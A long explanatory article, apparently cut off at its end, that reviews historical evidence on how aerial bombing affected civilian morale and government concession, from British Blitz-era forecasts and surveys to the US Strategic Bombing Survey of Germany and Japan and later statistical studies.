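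Officials were more explicit about panic. The first air raid precautions committee reported in 1924 that the most likely cause of chaos would be the "moral collapse" of the workers who ran vital public services. *Air-raid casualties in the First World War* (Jones, 2015) quotes Sir Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, who feared that "general panic would ensue" when the public, who had no idea what was coming, found out. In April 1939 the War Office told commanders that troops might, for example, have to restore order and organise queues if hungry crowds in the suburbs rushed the soup kitchens.

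Titmuss went through thousands of government papers and found almost no sign that these fears were based on more than instinct. Officials had accounts of Londoners sheltering in the Underground in 1917–18, and reports from railways and factories about how raids had affected their workers, but they had no figure for people's reactions comparable to the casualty rate.

A report of October 1938, signed by eighteen psychiatrists, suggested that there would be three psychiatric casualties for every physical one. Titmuss calculates that, with the government's estimates, this would have meant three to four million cases of acute panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in the first six months. His total is consistent with applying the ratio to the 1.2 million injured in the 1937 estimate, which gives 3.6 million. Including the dead would give 5.4 million. Either way, the psychiatric forecast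 tripled any error in the physical one.

The medical director of one London clinic expected a flood of neurosis cases as soon as Britain declared war, before any bombs had fallen. The Ministry of Health planned to treat only severe cases so that the rest would not swamp the hospitals.

The ministry received some contrary evidence. In May 1939 Mira, a professor of psychiatry in Barcelona, reported no marked increase in acute mental illness during the civil war and said that hysteria was very rare. Mira was more concerned about sleep and the many people injured by reckless drivers. This was one doctor's account of one city, but Barcelona had experienced the kind of bombing the British were trying to imagine.

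### What fell, and how many people it hurt

The mass raids on London began in September 1940, a year later than planners had feared. The simplest comparison is with the bombing itself.

| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Heaviest 24 hours on London | Up to 3,500 tons | 1,184 tons, by the highest German claim |
| Average on London in the opening weeks | 644 to 700 tons a day | About 200 tons a night, by German records |
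| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50, later 72 | 15 to 20 |
| Civilians killed | 600,000 in 60 days | 60,595 in the whole war |
| Houses destroyed | At least 500,000 in a year | About 222,000 in the whole war |

The tonnages are uncertain. HyperWar's *Tons of High Explosive aimed at United Kingdon Cities*, a table compiled from German sources, gives 18,800 tons for major night raids on London between September 1940 and May 1941. About 13,650 tons of that came in the first ten weeks, which gives the average of 200 tons a night. But *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45*, an appendix to Titmuss's history, estimates that only 8,200 tons fell on the London region in all of 1940 and 1941. The Germans counted bombs aimed at the city, including some that fell in rivers or open country, and they may have exaggerated. The British mostly had to work from the number of aircraft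 they thought had come, and radar counts of a formation could be wrong by several hundred per cent.

In the chapter *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss compares the forecast with what happened and concludes that the main error was the casualty rate. For the country as a whole, this is clearly right. By the end of 1941, about 57,000 tons of bombs had fallen on the United Kingdom, about one and a half times the 38,640 tons assumed in the 60-day calculation. The yearly figures in *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45* add up to about 184,000 killed and injured for 1940 and 1941, less than a tenth of the number predicted by the calculation. Many of those bombs fell outside crowded cities, where the Air Staff would have expected fewer casualties per ton. But the rate in the cities was also far below 50 casualties per ton, and close to the figure of 17 that the Home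 Office had received from Barcelona.

For London alone, the sizes of the errors in the forecast casualty rate and the expected tonnage depend on whose figures for the tonnage dropped are right. The German figures give about 5 casualties per ton in 1940 and 1941, which would make the forecast rate ten times too high. The British figures are lower, so they would put the forecast rate closer to the actual rate but the expected tonnage further from the actual amount.

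The German raid on London on the night of 10–11 May 1941 comes close to a direct test of these forecasts. According to Historic England, aircraft dropped more than 700 tons of high explosive, about the daily weight that the Air Ministry had forecast in 1939. At the Home Office's forecast casualty rate, 700 tons would have killed 16,800 people and seriously injured as many again. The raid killed just over 1,300 and seriously wounded just over 1,600.

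Planners overestimated some effects of bombing but underestimated how much damage each ton of bombs would do to houses. They also gave hardly any thought to people who would survive but have nowhere to live. Titmuss estimates that an average ton of high explosive on a large city destroyed 10 houses, made 25 temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged another 80. By June 1941 the raids had made about 2.25 million people homeless, and the scale of the problem surprised the authorities.

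Planners had based their forecasts of behaviour on these physical estimates, so a lighter attack than expected could by itself explain why fewer people broke down. The psychiatrists, however, had forecast a ratio of three psychiatric cases to each physical casualty, which can be checked against the actual number of casualties. The 184,000 physical casualties of 1940 and 1941 would have meant about 550,000 psychiatric cases. Some London hospitals had prepared wards for such patients, but *War on fear* (Burney, 2012) describes how these emergency stations closed as one report after another found no "bomb neurosis". Doctors could have missed milder or hidden illness, but half a million cases of acute panic and hysteria would have been hard to overlook. The ratio was therefore badly wrong, even when applied to the actual number of casualties.

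The first evacuation took place in September 1939, while people still expected the worst, yet fewer accepted help to leave than officials had expected. The Spectator (1950), reviewing Titmuss's book, noted that only 45 per cent of the expected number left under the official scheme, not counting people who made their own arrangements.

The raids were much lighter than the attack planners had imagined, so they could not show how people would have behaved under it. The 1937 estimate implied about 32,000 casualties a day. Two days of such bombing would have caused nearly as many casualties as London recorded in all of 1940, about 66,000. Titmuss accepted that if the attack had come as early and been as devastating as officials feared, events might not have refuted their anxiety about morale so emphatically.

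## What records and interviews from bombed cities showed

British officials recorded how people behaved during months of raids. The fullest evidence from Germany and Japan, which were bombed much more heavily, comes from interviews that American investigators conducted after each country surrendered.

### Illness, suicide and disorder in Britain

Psychiatrists had predicted mass neurosis, but Titmuss reports in *Argument of Strain* that attendance at hospitals and clinics for neurotic illness went down during the raids of 1940–41. The psychiatrist C. P. Blacker later studied a sample of more than 28,000 clinic cases from 1940–42 in England and Wales. The doctors treating these patients had linked only about 3 per cent of the cases to air raids, and at least a third of that group had a history of psychiatric trouble.

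The suicide rate also fell. Titmuss used the figures for women because recruitment into the armed forces distorted those for men. In 1941 the female rate was 20 per cent below its 1934–38 average, and stayed at about that level until 1943. Convictions for drunkenness dropped from an average of about 51,500 a year in the late 1930s to 38,700 in 1941 and 25,900 in 1942. Convictions for disorderly behaviour in the street fell too.

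These figures make a visible epidemic of breakdown very unlikely, but they are weaker evidence that bombing did people no psychological harm. Suicide rates usually fall in wartime, and during the First World War they fell even in neutral Sweden and Switzerland. Drunkenness convictions fell fastest after the heaviest raids had ended, when many of the young men who might otherwise have been convicted were in the armed forces.

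Official counts also depend on how strict the authorities are. Magistrates ordered the birching of 58 boys under fourteen in 1939 and 531 in 1941, but only 37 in 1944. Titmuss suspected that this was partly because people judged bad behaviour more severely when the country was in danger. Juvenile delinquency was the only one of his indicators to rise during the raids, and stricter police and magistrates could account for some of that rise.

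### Work, sleep and shelter

Attendance at work measures conduct more directly. The Research and Experiments Department of the Ministry of Home Security, which ran civil defence, studied absence after raids on many towns. It found that absence for personal reasons depended closely on damage to people's houses, and that no other factor was important. Workers who permanently lost their homes missed about six days on average. Titmuss thought this was a reasonable amount of time to find somewhere to live and bring the family back together.

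In the spring of 1941 thousands of people in Plymouth, Hull and Merseyside began leaving every evening to sleep in the countryside. This "trekking" alarmed officials, who feared that morale was giving way. Trekkers were certainly afraid, but they had found a practical way to get some sleep, and they missed no more work than people who slept at home, unless bombs had seriously damaged their houses. The chief constable of Lancashire saw nothing resembling panic among those leaving Liverpool, whom he described as cheerful but "quietly determined" to spend the night somewhere safer. In Exeter, the number of trekkers fell considerably within a few days of a raid in April 1942, according to the official *Detailed Summary of Air Raid Damage*.

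The government had also feared a "deep shelter mentality", in which people would go underground and be reluctant to come out. A count in November 1940 showed where the 3.2 million people of inner London were spending the night:

| Where people slept | Share of population |
|---|---|
| At home, outside any shelter | 60% |
| In domestic shelters, such as the steel Anderson shelter in the garden | 27% |
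| In public shelters, such as basements and railway arches | 8% |
| In Underground stations | 4% |
| In communal surface shelters | 1% |

Communal shelters of all kinds held 13 per cent of the population and were only about 40 per cent full. At their peak that autumn, they held at most about one Londoner in seven. Where people sheltered seems to have depended partly on their housing. In Bermondsey, a heavily bombed district with many old and shaky houses, only a quarter of people stayed in their homes, and nearly half went to railway arches, Underground stations and public shelters.

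By December some Londoners were taking too few precautions. In several South London boroughs, about half of the people with a shelter within very easy reach did not use it, although they had time to get there. The ministry estimated that if they had all taken shelter, half as many of the people exposed to 250-kilogram bombs would have been killed or seriously injured.

Fewer people left London during the bombing than had left in anticipation of it. Greater London lost about 17 per cent of its population between mid-1939 and the end of September that year, and about 12 per cent in the year from mid-1940. The comparison is imperfect because some of the people most inclined to leave had already gone. Still, when the London County Council visited 151,000 households in November 1940 to press parents to send their children away, 68 per cent replied that mothers and children would not or could not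 leave. Separation also distressed children. Titmuss reports that the most common sign of psychological disturbance among civilians was bed-wetting, mainly by children separated from their families by evacuation.

### Distress that the records missed

Harrisson's claim that doctors had overlooked an epidemic of hidden illness had some support within the medical profession. Croft (2016), in *War Neurosis and Civilian Mental Health in Britain*, quotes the psychoanalyst Edward Glover, who thought doctors had replaced a "mass neurosis myth" with an equally inaccurate "no neurosis myth". Glover believed people tended to express the strain of raids as bodily complaints, which their doctors treated as ordinary physical illness.

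*Air raids and the crowd* (Jones, 2016) collects some of the evidence for this view. Felix Brown, a psychiatrist at Guy's Hospital in London, saw more patients with medically unexplained symptoms and no history of mental illness. In August 1940 a doctor near Bristol told an official that cases of indigestion had increased, and put absence from work after severe bombing at 15 per cent or more. These were the impressions of individual doctors, who had no comparison group. Spicer, Stewart and Winser provided stronger evidence when they found that perforated stomach ulcers were related to the fall of bombs, since a patient can hardly conceal or imagine a perforation. German doctors reported something similar.

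Government policy gave people little reason to report psychological injury. Under a 1939 law, civilians could claim compensation for trauma only if it had a demonstrable physical cause. Burney describes a railway guard who suffered shock after bombs fell near his train. Officials refused to pay him because the nearest explosion had been 350 yards away and had not injured him physically. The Ministry of Pensions was also wary of research because it believed that "enquiries into neuroses breed neuroses" and that the public would have to pay for them.

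Jones and colleagues found little evidence that admissions for formal mental illness rose appreciably, and they attribute this partly to civilians having little to gain from going into hospital. The number of people who were ill is therefore uncertain. Without the prospect of a pension or a hospital bed, some may have recovered more quickly, and others may have suffered at home, unrecorded. Croft argues that the authorities' definitions of war neurosis helped to produce the low count, but does not claim that they concealed a large number of psychiatric casualties.

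The best-known wartime survey of neurosis also had a political purpose. According to Jones, the government asked the psychiatrist Aubrey Lewis for a report to convince the United States that Britain had not lost its resolve. Lewis used records from general practitioners, casualty departments and mental health units, and in 1942 reported no significant increase in psychiatric illness. But a year later he warned that the full effects of the strain might appear only after the war.

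The historian Clive Ponting argued in 1990 that the "Blitz spirit" owed more to propaganda and a censored press than to reality. Angus Calder, another historian, found ample evidence in 1991 of "widespread fear and paranoia bordering on panic" in Britain in 1940. Ponting is right that propaganda shaped the popular picture. *Citizens at war* (Rhodes, 2015), a report of a talk by Jones, mentions the film *London Can Take It!*, which served largely to persuade Americans that Britain would hold out. But newspaper censorship does not explain what officials found in studies made for their own use. Jones, Woolven and Wessely reviewed restricted government investigations and intelligence reports in *Public Panic and Morale* and concluded that panic was rare and arose in defined circumstances.

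There were exceptions. At Ramsgate, on the Kent coast, thousands of people lived in squalid conditions in railway tunnels, and the authorities sent in troops to clear them out. There were also reports of panic in Coventry on one night of very heavy bombing. But when a bomb sent a blast down the escalators at Bank station in London, a doctor who happened to be there treated 40 people and found none of them hysterical. As Jones pointed out in his talk, the war lasted so long that a historian can find examples of either reaction. The counts of absence and shelter use are better evidence than such stories of how most people behaved, though we can learn much less from them about how people felt.

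Some observers may also have arrived too late to see the worst cases. *Work for Air Raid Victims*, a 1941 article in a mental health journal, describes a worker who found no widespread loss of nerve in a badly bombed town. But 40 per cent of the population had left before she arrived, possibly including those who had suffered most.

### The survey of Hull and Birmingham

The most ambitious British attempt to measure the effects of raids began in August 1941. Solly Zuckerman, an anatomist who studied bomb injuries for the Ministry of Home Security, wanted better evidence than the existing morale reports, which he thought were full of anecdote. A local report reproduced in MOI Digital's *A History of the Ministry of Information, 1939-46* illustrates the problem. After a parachute mine fell on a district of Hull in March 1941, its writer judged that people were badly shocked but recovered quickly,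 and took this as a sign of high morale. The writer had talked to many residents but gave no way to check the judgement or compare it with another town.

Zuckerman worked with the physicist J. D. Bernal. Their plan, the Ministry of Home Security's *Social and economic study of the effects of air raids on towns* (1941), covered Hull as a typical port and Birmingham for its industry. It called for data on the raids themselves, food, rest centres, repairs, transport and the long-term effect on morale. Bombs had already damaged about half the houses in Hull when work began.

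To measure neurosis, the team interviewed a random sample of about 900 people in Hull, mainly dock workers, between November 1941 and January 1942. Russell Fraser, the psychiatrist who designed this part, had interviewers ask about sleep, drinking, smoking and bodily symptoms rather than how frightened people had been. The interviewers implied that everyone had such symptoms, so that nobody would feel they were confessing to weakness. Because the raids came at night, Fraser classed people who were abnormally anxious during the day as neurotic. According to Burney, the team recognised that its grading was rather crude.

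The surviving figures for symptoms should be treated with caution. Rhodes gives a sample of 700, of whom 53 per cent had no symptoms, while 20 per cent of the men and 53 per cent of the women had slight to moderate neurosis. Unless many others had severe neurosis, these percentages are consistent only if about four-fifths of the sample were women, which is hard to reconcile with a study of dock workers. The figures still suggest that mild symptoms were common, especially among women, in a city where people kept working.

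Zuckerman and Bernal reported in April 1942 that there was "no evidence of breakdown of morale" at the intensity of bombing the two cities had experienced. They found no panic and no measurable effect on health, and they called trekking "a considered response to the situation". The Ministry of Home Security's *Note on the sociological effect of the air raids* (1942) reported that the raids on Birmingham had killed about 2,000 people, or 0.2 per cent of the population, and had interfered little with work or morale.

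The report ended with a guess that raids would have to be about five times more intense than any Britain had yet suffered before the life and work of a town broke down completely. Burney found that earlier drafts had contained the same sentence with a blank for the number. The figure could not have come from the survey, because no town in it had broken down.

### Lindemann's case for destroying German houses

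On 30 March 1942, nine days before the final report, Churchill's chief scientific adviser, the physicist Frederick Lindemann, sent him a one-page paper that drew on the survey. The drafts that Zuckerman and Bernal (1942), in *Casualty survey reports*, left in the archive include one of 13 March, so Lindemann could have seen preliminary results. Time.Graphics' *The Cherwell Memorandum* reproduces the paper under the title Lindemann held as a peer. Its argument had four steps:

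- One ton of bombs on a built-up area demolishes 20 to 40 dwellings and makes 100 to 200 people homeless.
- Britain could expect to have about 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943, each dropping about 40 tons before it was lost.
- If half of those bombs hit the 58 largest German towns, most of the 22 million people living there would lose their homes.
- People mind losing their homes even more than losing friends or relatives, so this would break their spirit.

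Lindemann's arithmetic is consistent, but the numbers he used were optimistic. Half the load would be 200,000 tons, which at his rate would make 20 to 40 million people homeless. Titmuss later estimated that a ton destroyed only 10 houses in a large British city, so Lindemann's figure for demolished dwellings looks more like a total that includes houses made temporarily uninhabitable. Sir Henry Tizard, another government scientist, objected on 15 April that there would be only about 7,000 bombers and that only a quarter of the bombs would land on target. He expected no more than 50,000 tons to do so, which at Lindemann's rate would make 5 to 10 million people homeless.

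The last step, from lost houses to a broken spirit, had the least evidence behind it. Lindemann wrote that in Hull "signs of strain were evident" although the damage had been modest, and he reasoned that much greater damage would cause much greater strain. Zuckerman later protested that this was "the very reverse of what we had stated". The survey had found anxiety in Hull and accepted that a heavy enough attack might stop a town from functioning, but it had found no breakdown from which to extrapolate. The best measure of how losing a home affected people's behavior was the six days of work they missed. Neither that figure nor the survey showed whether homeless people would turn against a war or force their government to end it.

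The Cabinet asked a judge, John Singleton, to consider the competing claims. In May he reported that if Russia could hold Germany on land, he doubted whether Germany would stand 12 to 18 months of continuous and intensified bombing. Historians disagree about how much Lindemann's paper influenced the area bombing policy, which had influential supporters before he wrote it. Attacks on German cities became much more intense than any in Britain. Jones reports that bombing killed about 0.5 per cent of the residents of Coventry and Plymouth, and Rhodes reports that it killed almost 6 per cent of the people of Hamburg.

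### What Germans told the Bombing Survey

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the bombing of Germany killed 305,000 civilians, wounded 780,000 and destroyed more than 1.8 million homes. It studied morale in 34 towns in the American, British and French zones of occupation, but had no access to the Soviet zone. Some of the towns had not been bombed, while one had been hit with almost 50,000 tons of bombs. Interviewers gave each person one of two questionnaires. One asked people from bombed towns directly about air raids. The other, used in both bombed and unbombed towns, began with life under the occupation and left most questions about bombing until the end, to hide the purpose of the interview.

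The answers depended heavily on the questionnaire. When interviewers asked directly whether the continuing raids had changed people's opinion of the war, 43 per cent said they had lost hope of victory. On the less direct questionnaire, which asked what had made people think the war was lost, only 15 per cent named air raids, while 48 per cent named military defeats and 24 per cent Allied superiority. The Survey therefore trusted comparisons between groups who had answered the same question more than any single percentage. The indirect answers suggest that many Germans lost hope because they thought their armed forces could not win, although fleets of Allied bombers flying overhead unopposed helped convince them of this.

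In heavily bombed towns, 94 per cent of people called bombing the hardest thing civilians had to bear, as did 88 per cent even in towns that had not been bombed. More than a third of people who had been through a big raid described severe or lasting fear. Only about a third said they had got used to raids, while 28 per cent had become more and more afraid. Roughly 70 per cent of the foreign workers who filled in questionnaires for the Survey, however, said they had got used to the raids. The Survey's explanation was that the foreigners expected bombing to bring liberation, while the Germans expected it to bring defeat.

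People who had been extremely frightened were no more willing to surrender than people who had stayed calm. Political loyalty mattered far more than fear. In heavily bombed towns, 20 per cent of convinced Nazis and 65 per cent of non-Nazis said they had been willing to accept unconditional surrender. These figures probably exaggerate the gap, because interviewers decided who was a convinced Nazi partly from opinions voiced in the same interview. Someone who admitted wanting to fight on would have been more likely to be classified as one.

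Most Germans also kept working. One 25-year-old woman from Duisburg worked in a steelworks kitchen until May 1944, shortly before her baby was born. That October, during two days of huge raids, she ran through burning streets to a bunker carrying her baby. She expected to die and lost the desire to live. People in the cellars cursed the party leaders, and she listened to British radio. Yet before she stopped work, she had stayed home for only seven or eight days after raids. She said she kept going in because work was a duty, absence was forbidden and she needed the money.

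The regime also made opposition dangerous. In 1944 the Gestapo, the secret police, arrested about one in every 1,200 German adults for a political or religious offence. Members of opposition groups agreed that bombing raids made people more willing to listen to them. But members in Hanover also reported that looking after their families left people no time or energy to prepare a revolution, a constraint that the theorists who predicted revolt had overlooked.

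### Why heavier bombing had little further effect

The Survey sorted its towns into four groups by the weight of bombs they had received. On most of its measures, the largest difference was between unbombed towns and lightly bombed ones.

| Average bombs per town | None | 500 tons | 6,000 tons | 30,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed leaders wanted the best for them | 62% | 52% | 44% | 48% |
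| News of raids elsewhere weakened their will to continue | 71% | 79% | 79% | 72% |
| Began listening to Allied radio during the war | 27% | 38% | 35% | 36% |
| Average days off work in 1944 | 17 | 22 | 21 | 24 |

Trust in leaders was 10 percentage points lower in lightly bombed towns than in unbombed ones, and a further 8 points lower in moderately bombed towns. It was slightly higher in the most heavily bombed towns than in the moderately bombed ones, although they had received five times as many bombs. Time off work was highest under the heaviest bombing, but the Survey attributed this partly to damage that kept people from working, whatever their morale.

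The Survey considered three explanations for these diminishing returns. The first was that people with the lowest morale had left the worst-hit cities, so the people it interviewed there were hardier. The second was apathy, since exhausted people might stop thinking about politics and so stop criticising their leaders. In the most heavily bombed towns 12 per cent of people reported apathy or fatigue, more than elsewhere, though the Survey admitted that it had too few measures to settle the point. The third was that heavy bombing had stiffened resistance by making people angry with the Allies. The Survey rejected this because people in heavily bombed towns were no more likely to blame the Allies than people in unbombed ones.

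Losses in a person's own household predicted morale better than the tonnage dropped on the town. Morale was high among 59 per cent of people who had suffered no injury, bereavement, property damage or loss of health or sleep, but among only 35 per cent of those with the most severe losses. The decline in morale showed little sign of levelling off as personal losses grew worse. But heavier bombing did not add many people to the worst-affected groups. In towns that had received 6,000 tons, 67 per cent of residents had suffered serious personal effects, compared with 72 per cent in towns that had received 30,000 tons. Many later bombs presumably fell on districts that earlier raids had already wrecked or emptied.

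The Survey concluded that the Allies would have lowered morale more by spreading light raids over many towns than by concentrating heavy ones on a few. But its comparison cannot support so firm a conclusion. The Allies did not choose their targets at random, so heavily bombed towns may have differed from the others before the war in size, industry or politics. The movement of evacuees also distorted the results. Unbombed towns had air raid alarms and took in refugees with frightening stories, so comparing them with bombed towns understates the campaign's total effect.

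Even if the lesson was right, lower morale would not necessarily have ended the war sooner. In bombed towns, 57 per cent of people reported having been willing to surrender, as did 51 per cent in unbombed towns, yet the government had fought on.

### Interviews with the defeated

Germans facing an occupying army had reason to hide any anger at the bombing, as well as to play down their earlier loyalty. About half said they did not blame the Allies for the raids, which was a safe answer to give an American investigator. But about a third did blame them, and some were openly abusive, so fear of the occupiers had not silenced everyone.

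The interviews also relied on memory. The Survey found almost nobody whose morale had risen because of bombing, even temporarily, but it acknowledged that wartime interviews might have recorded more temporary increases. Someone who felt defiant for a week in 1943 could easily have forgotten it by the time of the interviews in the summer of 1945. The interviews are therefore poor evidence on whether the first raids produced a rally effect.

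Wartime documents don't rely on later memories, but they have their own biases. The Survey analysed 2,200 captured German letters, many full of fear and exhaustion. The writers knew that a censor might read them and often wanted to spare relatives at the front, so the letters probably understate distress. The secret morale reports that local agents wrote for Nazi officials could be surprisingly frank. In January 1943 the security police in Krefeld, a Rhineland town bombed early in the war, reported that people there were very pleased Berlin had been hit again, because they felt Berliners had shown them little sympathy. Reports like this are good evidence of grumbling and resentment between regions. But people who feared arrest would have hidden more dangerous opinions from anyone likely to report them.

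None of these sources gave wartime leaders reliable numbers. The Survey criticised the Allied command for not trying to measure German morale during the war, even though pilot studies of letters, prisoners and foreign workers had shown this was possible.

### The Japanese study

The Survey went on to study Japan, where American bombers burned dozens of cities in 1945 and dropped two atomic bombs. Its report on civilians, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The effects of strategic bombing on Japanese morale* (1947), deals with people's willingness and capacity to work and make sacrifices for the war. The main figures appear in the Pacific volume of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report*. Looking back after the surrender, people dated the moment when they had stopped believing that Japan could win:

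| Date | Share who believed Japan could not win |
|---|---|
| December 1944 | 10% |
| March 1945 | 19% |
| June 1945 | 46% |
| Just before the surrender in August | 68% |

More than half of those who had lost hope gave air attack, apart from the atomic bombs, as the main reason, and a third gave military defeats. Sixty-four per cent of the population said that at some point before the surrender they had felt personally unable to go on with the war. Most of them blamed air attack, about a quarter blamed shortages of food and other goods, and fewer than a tenth blamed military defeats.

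Bombing is therefore more prominent in the Japanese answers than in the German ones. One likely reason is that Allied armies had not reached Japan's main islands, so for most civilians the bombers were the most visible sign that the war was going badly. But the rise in pessimism cannot measure the effect of bombing alone. Food rations shrank and Japan lost battles in the same months, and people were reconstructing their opinions from memory under American occupation.

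Even this loss of hope did not lead to revolt. About a quarter of the people in Japan's cities fled or were evacuated, and spread discouragement wherever they went. But the Survey found that habits of obedience, backed by the police, kept the population under control until the end of the war. Most people still had faith in the emperor, and the Survey thought they would probably have faced death passively if he had ordered them to keep fighting.

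## Statistical studies of bombing and its political effects

In interviews, people in Germany and Japan described losing hope while their governments fought on. But two defeated countries are not enough to establish whether this is typical, and people looking back on a lost war may misjudge what changed their minds. Some researchers have since compared many bombing campaigns to see whether the government under attack conceded. Others have compared places within one country that received different amounts of bombing, ideally by chance, to see how people there changed.

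### Did governments concede?

Robert Pape's *Bombing to Win*, the best-known comparison of bombing campaigns, analyses more than thirty of them and reconstructs in detail those against Germany, Japan, Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Pape asks how exposed the target's civilians were, how exposed its military strategy was, and whether its government gave way. He concludes that air power can succeed by attacking the enemy's military strategy, but that attacks on its economy, people or leaders rarely work.

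Horowitz and Reiter (2001), in *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?*, tested similar claims on every attempt at air coercion they identified from 1917 to 1999. The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013) quotes their totals of 19 successes (36 per cent) and 34 failures. They used a probit model, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of a yes-or-no outcome with the others held constant. Coercion was more likely to work when the target's armed forces were more vulnerable, but greater civilian vulnerability made no difference. Success was less likely when the attacker demanded a change of leadership, which makes sense because the leaders deciding whether to concede would lose their jobs.

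The target's type of government had no effect either. This counts against the theory that frightened citizens force their leaders to make peace, because if that were true, elected leaders should concede more readily than dictators.

However, 53 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Suppose civilians were highly exposed in half the cases. With an overall success rate of 36 per cent, the success rates of the two halves would have to differ by about 26 percentage points before a simple comparison could confidently rule out chance. Punishing civilians could therefore raise the success rate by 10 or 15 points without the data showing it. The finding that military vulnerability matters is better supported, because that effect was detectable even with so few cases.

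### Threats that succeed and cases that are hard to code

If a threat works completely, there is no bombing campaign to study. In March 1939 Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague unless the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, accepted German occupation. Hácha signed before any bombs fell, although German troops were also ready to invade. A list of air campaigns would leave this case out. Horowitz and Reiter define coercion as a threat, so they could include such cases, but researchers can count only recorded threats. Some governments also give in because they fear an attack, without waiting for an ultimatum.

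Leaving out these cases can distort the results badly. Suppose 100 governments face a threat to bomb their cities and 60 give in at once. The attacker bombs the other 40, and eight of them concede. In all, 68 of the 100 governments have conceded, but a study of bombing campaigns would include only the 40 that were bombed and find a success rate of 20 per cent. The governments that held out were probably those least moved by the prospect of civilian deaths, so it would be unsurprising if actual deaths did not move them. The bias can also run the other way if historians overlook bluffs that everyone ignored.

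Attackers also choose when to bomb civilians. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011), in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, warn that states may do so when rising costs put victory in doubt. Such bombing would then be most common in wars already going badly. It could look useless even if it helped a little, just as a drug can look harmful if doctors give it only to their sickest patients.

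Researchers also have to decide what each case shows. In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days, hitting barracks, factories and transport links, and President Slobodan Milošević agreed to withdraw his forces from Kosovo. The campaign appears to have succeeded, but scholars disagree about why. Popovic describes two explanations in *Strongmen Cry Too*. Some scholars think economic hardship damaged Milošević's public standing and forced him to settle, while others stress the harm to the small elite that kept him in power. A researcher who accepts the explanation based on public hardship would count Kosovo as a success for punishment, but one who accepts the explanation based on the elite would have to decide whether it belongs with punishment or with attacks on leaders.

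Because Horowitz and Reiter's dataset has only 53 cases, reclassifying three of them could move the overall success rate from 36 per cent to as low as 30 or as high as 42 per cent. It could change the comparison between strategies by much more.

Pape's critics have questioned both his cases and his categories. An essay in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, points out that since 1996 scholars have reinterpreted the campaigns behind his argument. Mendes (2019), in *Air Power Meets Clausewitz*, challenges the premise that coercion differs fundamentally from war. This objection is most serious for denial, because a government that gives in to denial does so when it expects to lose. The finding that denial works is therefore close to the claim that states tend to stop fighting when they are losing. It is still a useful warning to anyone who hopes to win easily by frightening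 civilians, but it is weaker evidence for the special powers of coercion than it first appears.

### Why Japan surrendered

Japan's surrender in August 1945 is the hardest case to code, because several kinds of pressure peaked within days of each other. American bombers had already burned dozens of cities, and the country was running out of fuel and food. Inoue, Weinstein and Yamagishi (2025) report in *Martyrs, Morale, and Militarism* that American submarine and air attacks had sunk 81 per cent of Japan's shipping tonnage.

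On 6 August the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The Soviet Union declared war two days later and invaded Japanese-held Manchuria early on 9 August. Later that morning a second atomic bomb hit Nagasaki. Japan's six-man Supreme War Council met the same day and split evenly over what terms to accept. That night the emperor sided with those who wanted to accept the Allied terms as long as he kept his position.

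Pape explains the surrender as a case of denial. Japan's army planned to inflict so many casualties during an invasion that the United States would negotiate. On Pape's account, the blockade had weakened the forces needed for this plan, and the Soviet attack convinced army leaders that the plan would fail. He gives little weight to civilian suffering, whether from firebombs or atomic bombs.

The argument that the atomic bombs brought about Japan's surrender is that they gave a divided leadership a sudden reason to decide. Even if they did, they may have worked through denial, by undermining the army's plan, as well as through punishment, by threatening civilians. The plan depended on an American invasion, and an enemy that could destroy a city with one aircraft might not need to invade. The blockade also worked in both ways, since it left civilians hungry and aircraft without fuel. The Soviet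 declaration of war had a diplomatic effect as well, because it ended Japanese hopes that Moscow would help negotiate a peace.

Emperor Hirohito gave different explanations for Japan's surrender to different audiences. On 15 August 1945 he told the public that the enemy had used "a new and most cruel bomb". Two days later, in a message to the armed forces, he cited the Soviet entry into the war and did not mention the bomb. He may have chosen whichever reason each audience would accept more easily, so his statements do not settle which mattered more.

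In 1946 the United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged that Japan would probably have surrendered before November 1945 even without the atomic bombs or the Soviet attack. Inoue and colleagues cite this judgement to support the view that the blockade would have been enough, though the Survey itself gave more credit to conventional air power. The Survey's judgement was about events that never happened, and it relied heavily on what Japanese officials said after their defeat.

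In a statistical comparison, Japan counts as one success in which both civilians and the armed forces were extremely vulnerable, so it does little to show which kind of vulnerability mattered. Most ordinary Japanese people had stopped expecting victory, but they had no vote in the council, so public opinion does not resolve the question either.

### Wind and treason trials in Germany

For Germany, the most obvious test of whether bombing turned people against the regime is misleading. Heavily bombed towns did have more resistance, but an industrial city might have been both a likelier target and home to more opponents of the Nazis anyway. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2020), in *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance*, therefore looked for differences in bombing that had nothing to do with a town's politics. They found them in the weather, and used them as follows:

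1. They collected the records of the People's Court, which tried political crimes, for 1943 and 1944. These covered almost 2,000 defendants, accused of anything from defeatist remarks to the July 1944 plot to kill Hitler.
2. For each case they noted where and in which month the resistance had started, and they matched this to the tonnage of bombs dropped on 936 towns and cities.
3. Using daily wind speeds from 146 weather stations, they estimated how the wind affected bombing at different distances from the airfields in eastern England.
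4. They used these estimates to predict how much bombing each town would receive each month because of the wind.
5. They compared months within the same town, allowing for changes that affected all towns at once, to see whether resistance rose when the wind brought more bombs.

Strong wind reduces an aircraft's range, even if it blows from behind on the way out. In still air, a bomber flying at 200 miles an hour takes six hours to reach a target 600 miles away and return. With a wind of 50 miles an hour along the route, it takes 2.4 hours in one direction and four in the other, or 6.4 in all. Crews were therefore more likely to attack towns closer to England on windy days. A town's politics could not affect the wind, so the wind made the choice of targets partly random.

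Using this method, Adena and colleagues estimated that doubling the tonnage of bombs increased the number of new resistance cases by 4.8 per cent. They found no significant effect when they compared months within towns without using wind data. They attribute this to the Allies bombing the most important cities first, when their bomber forces were still small.

The 4.8 per cent figure is not simply the growth in the total number of opponents. Fewer than 2,000 defendants were spread over 936 towns and 24 months, so most towns had no case in a typical month, and the researchers added one to each count so that they could take logarithms.

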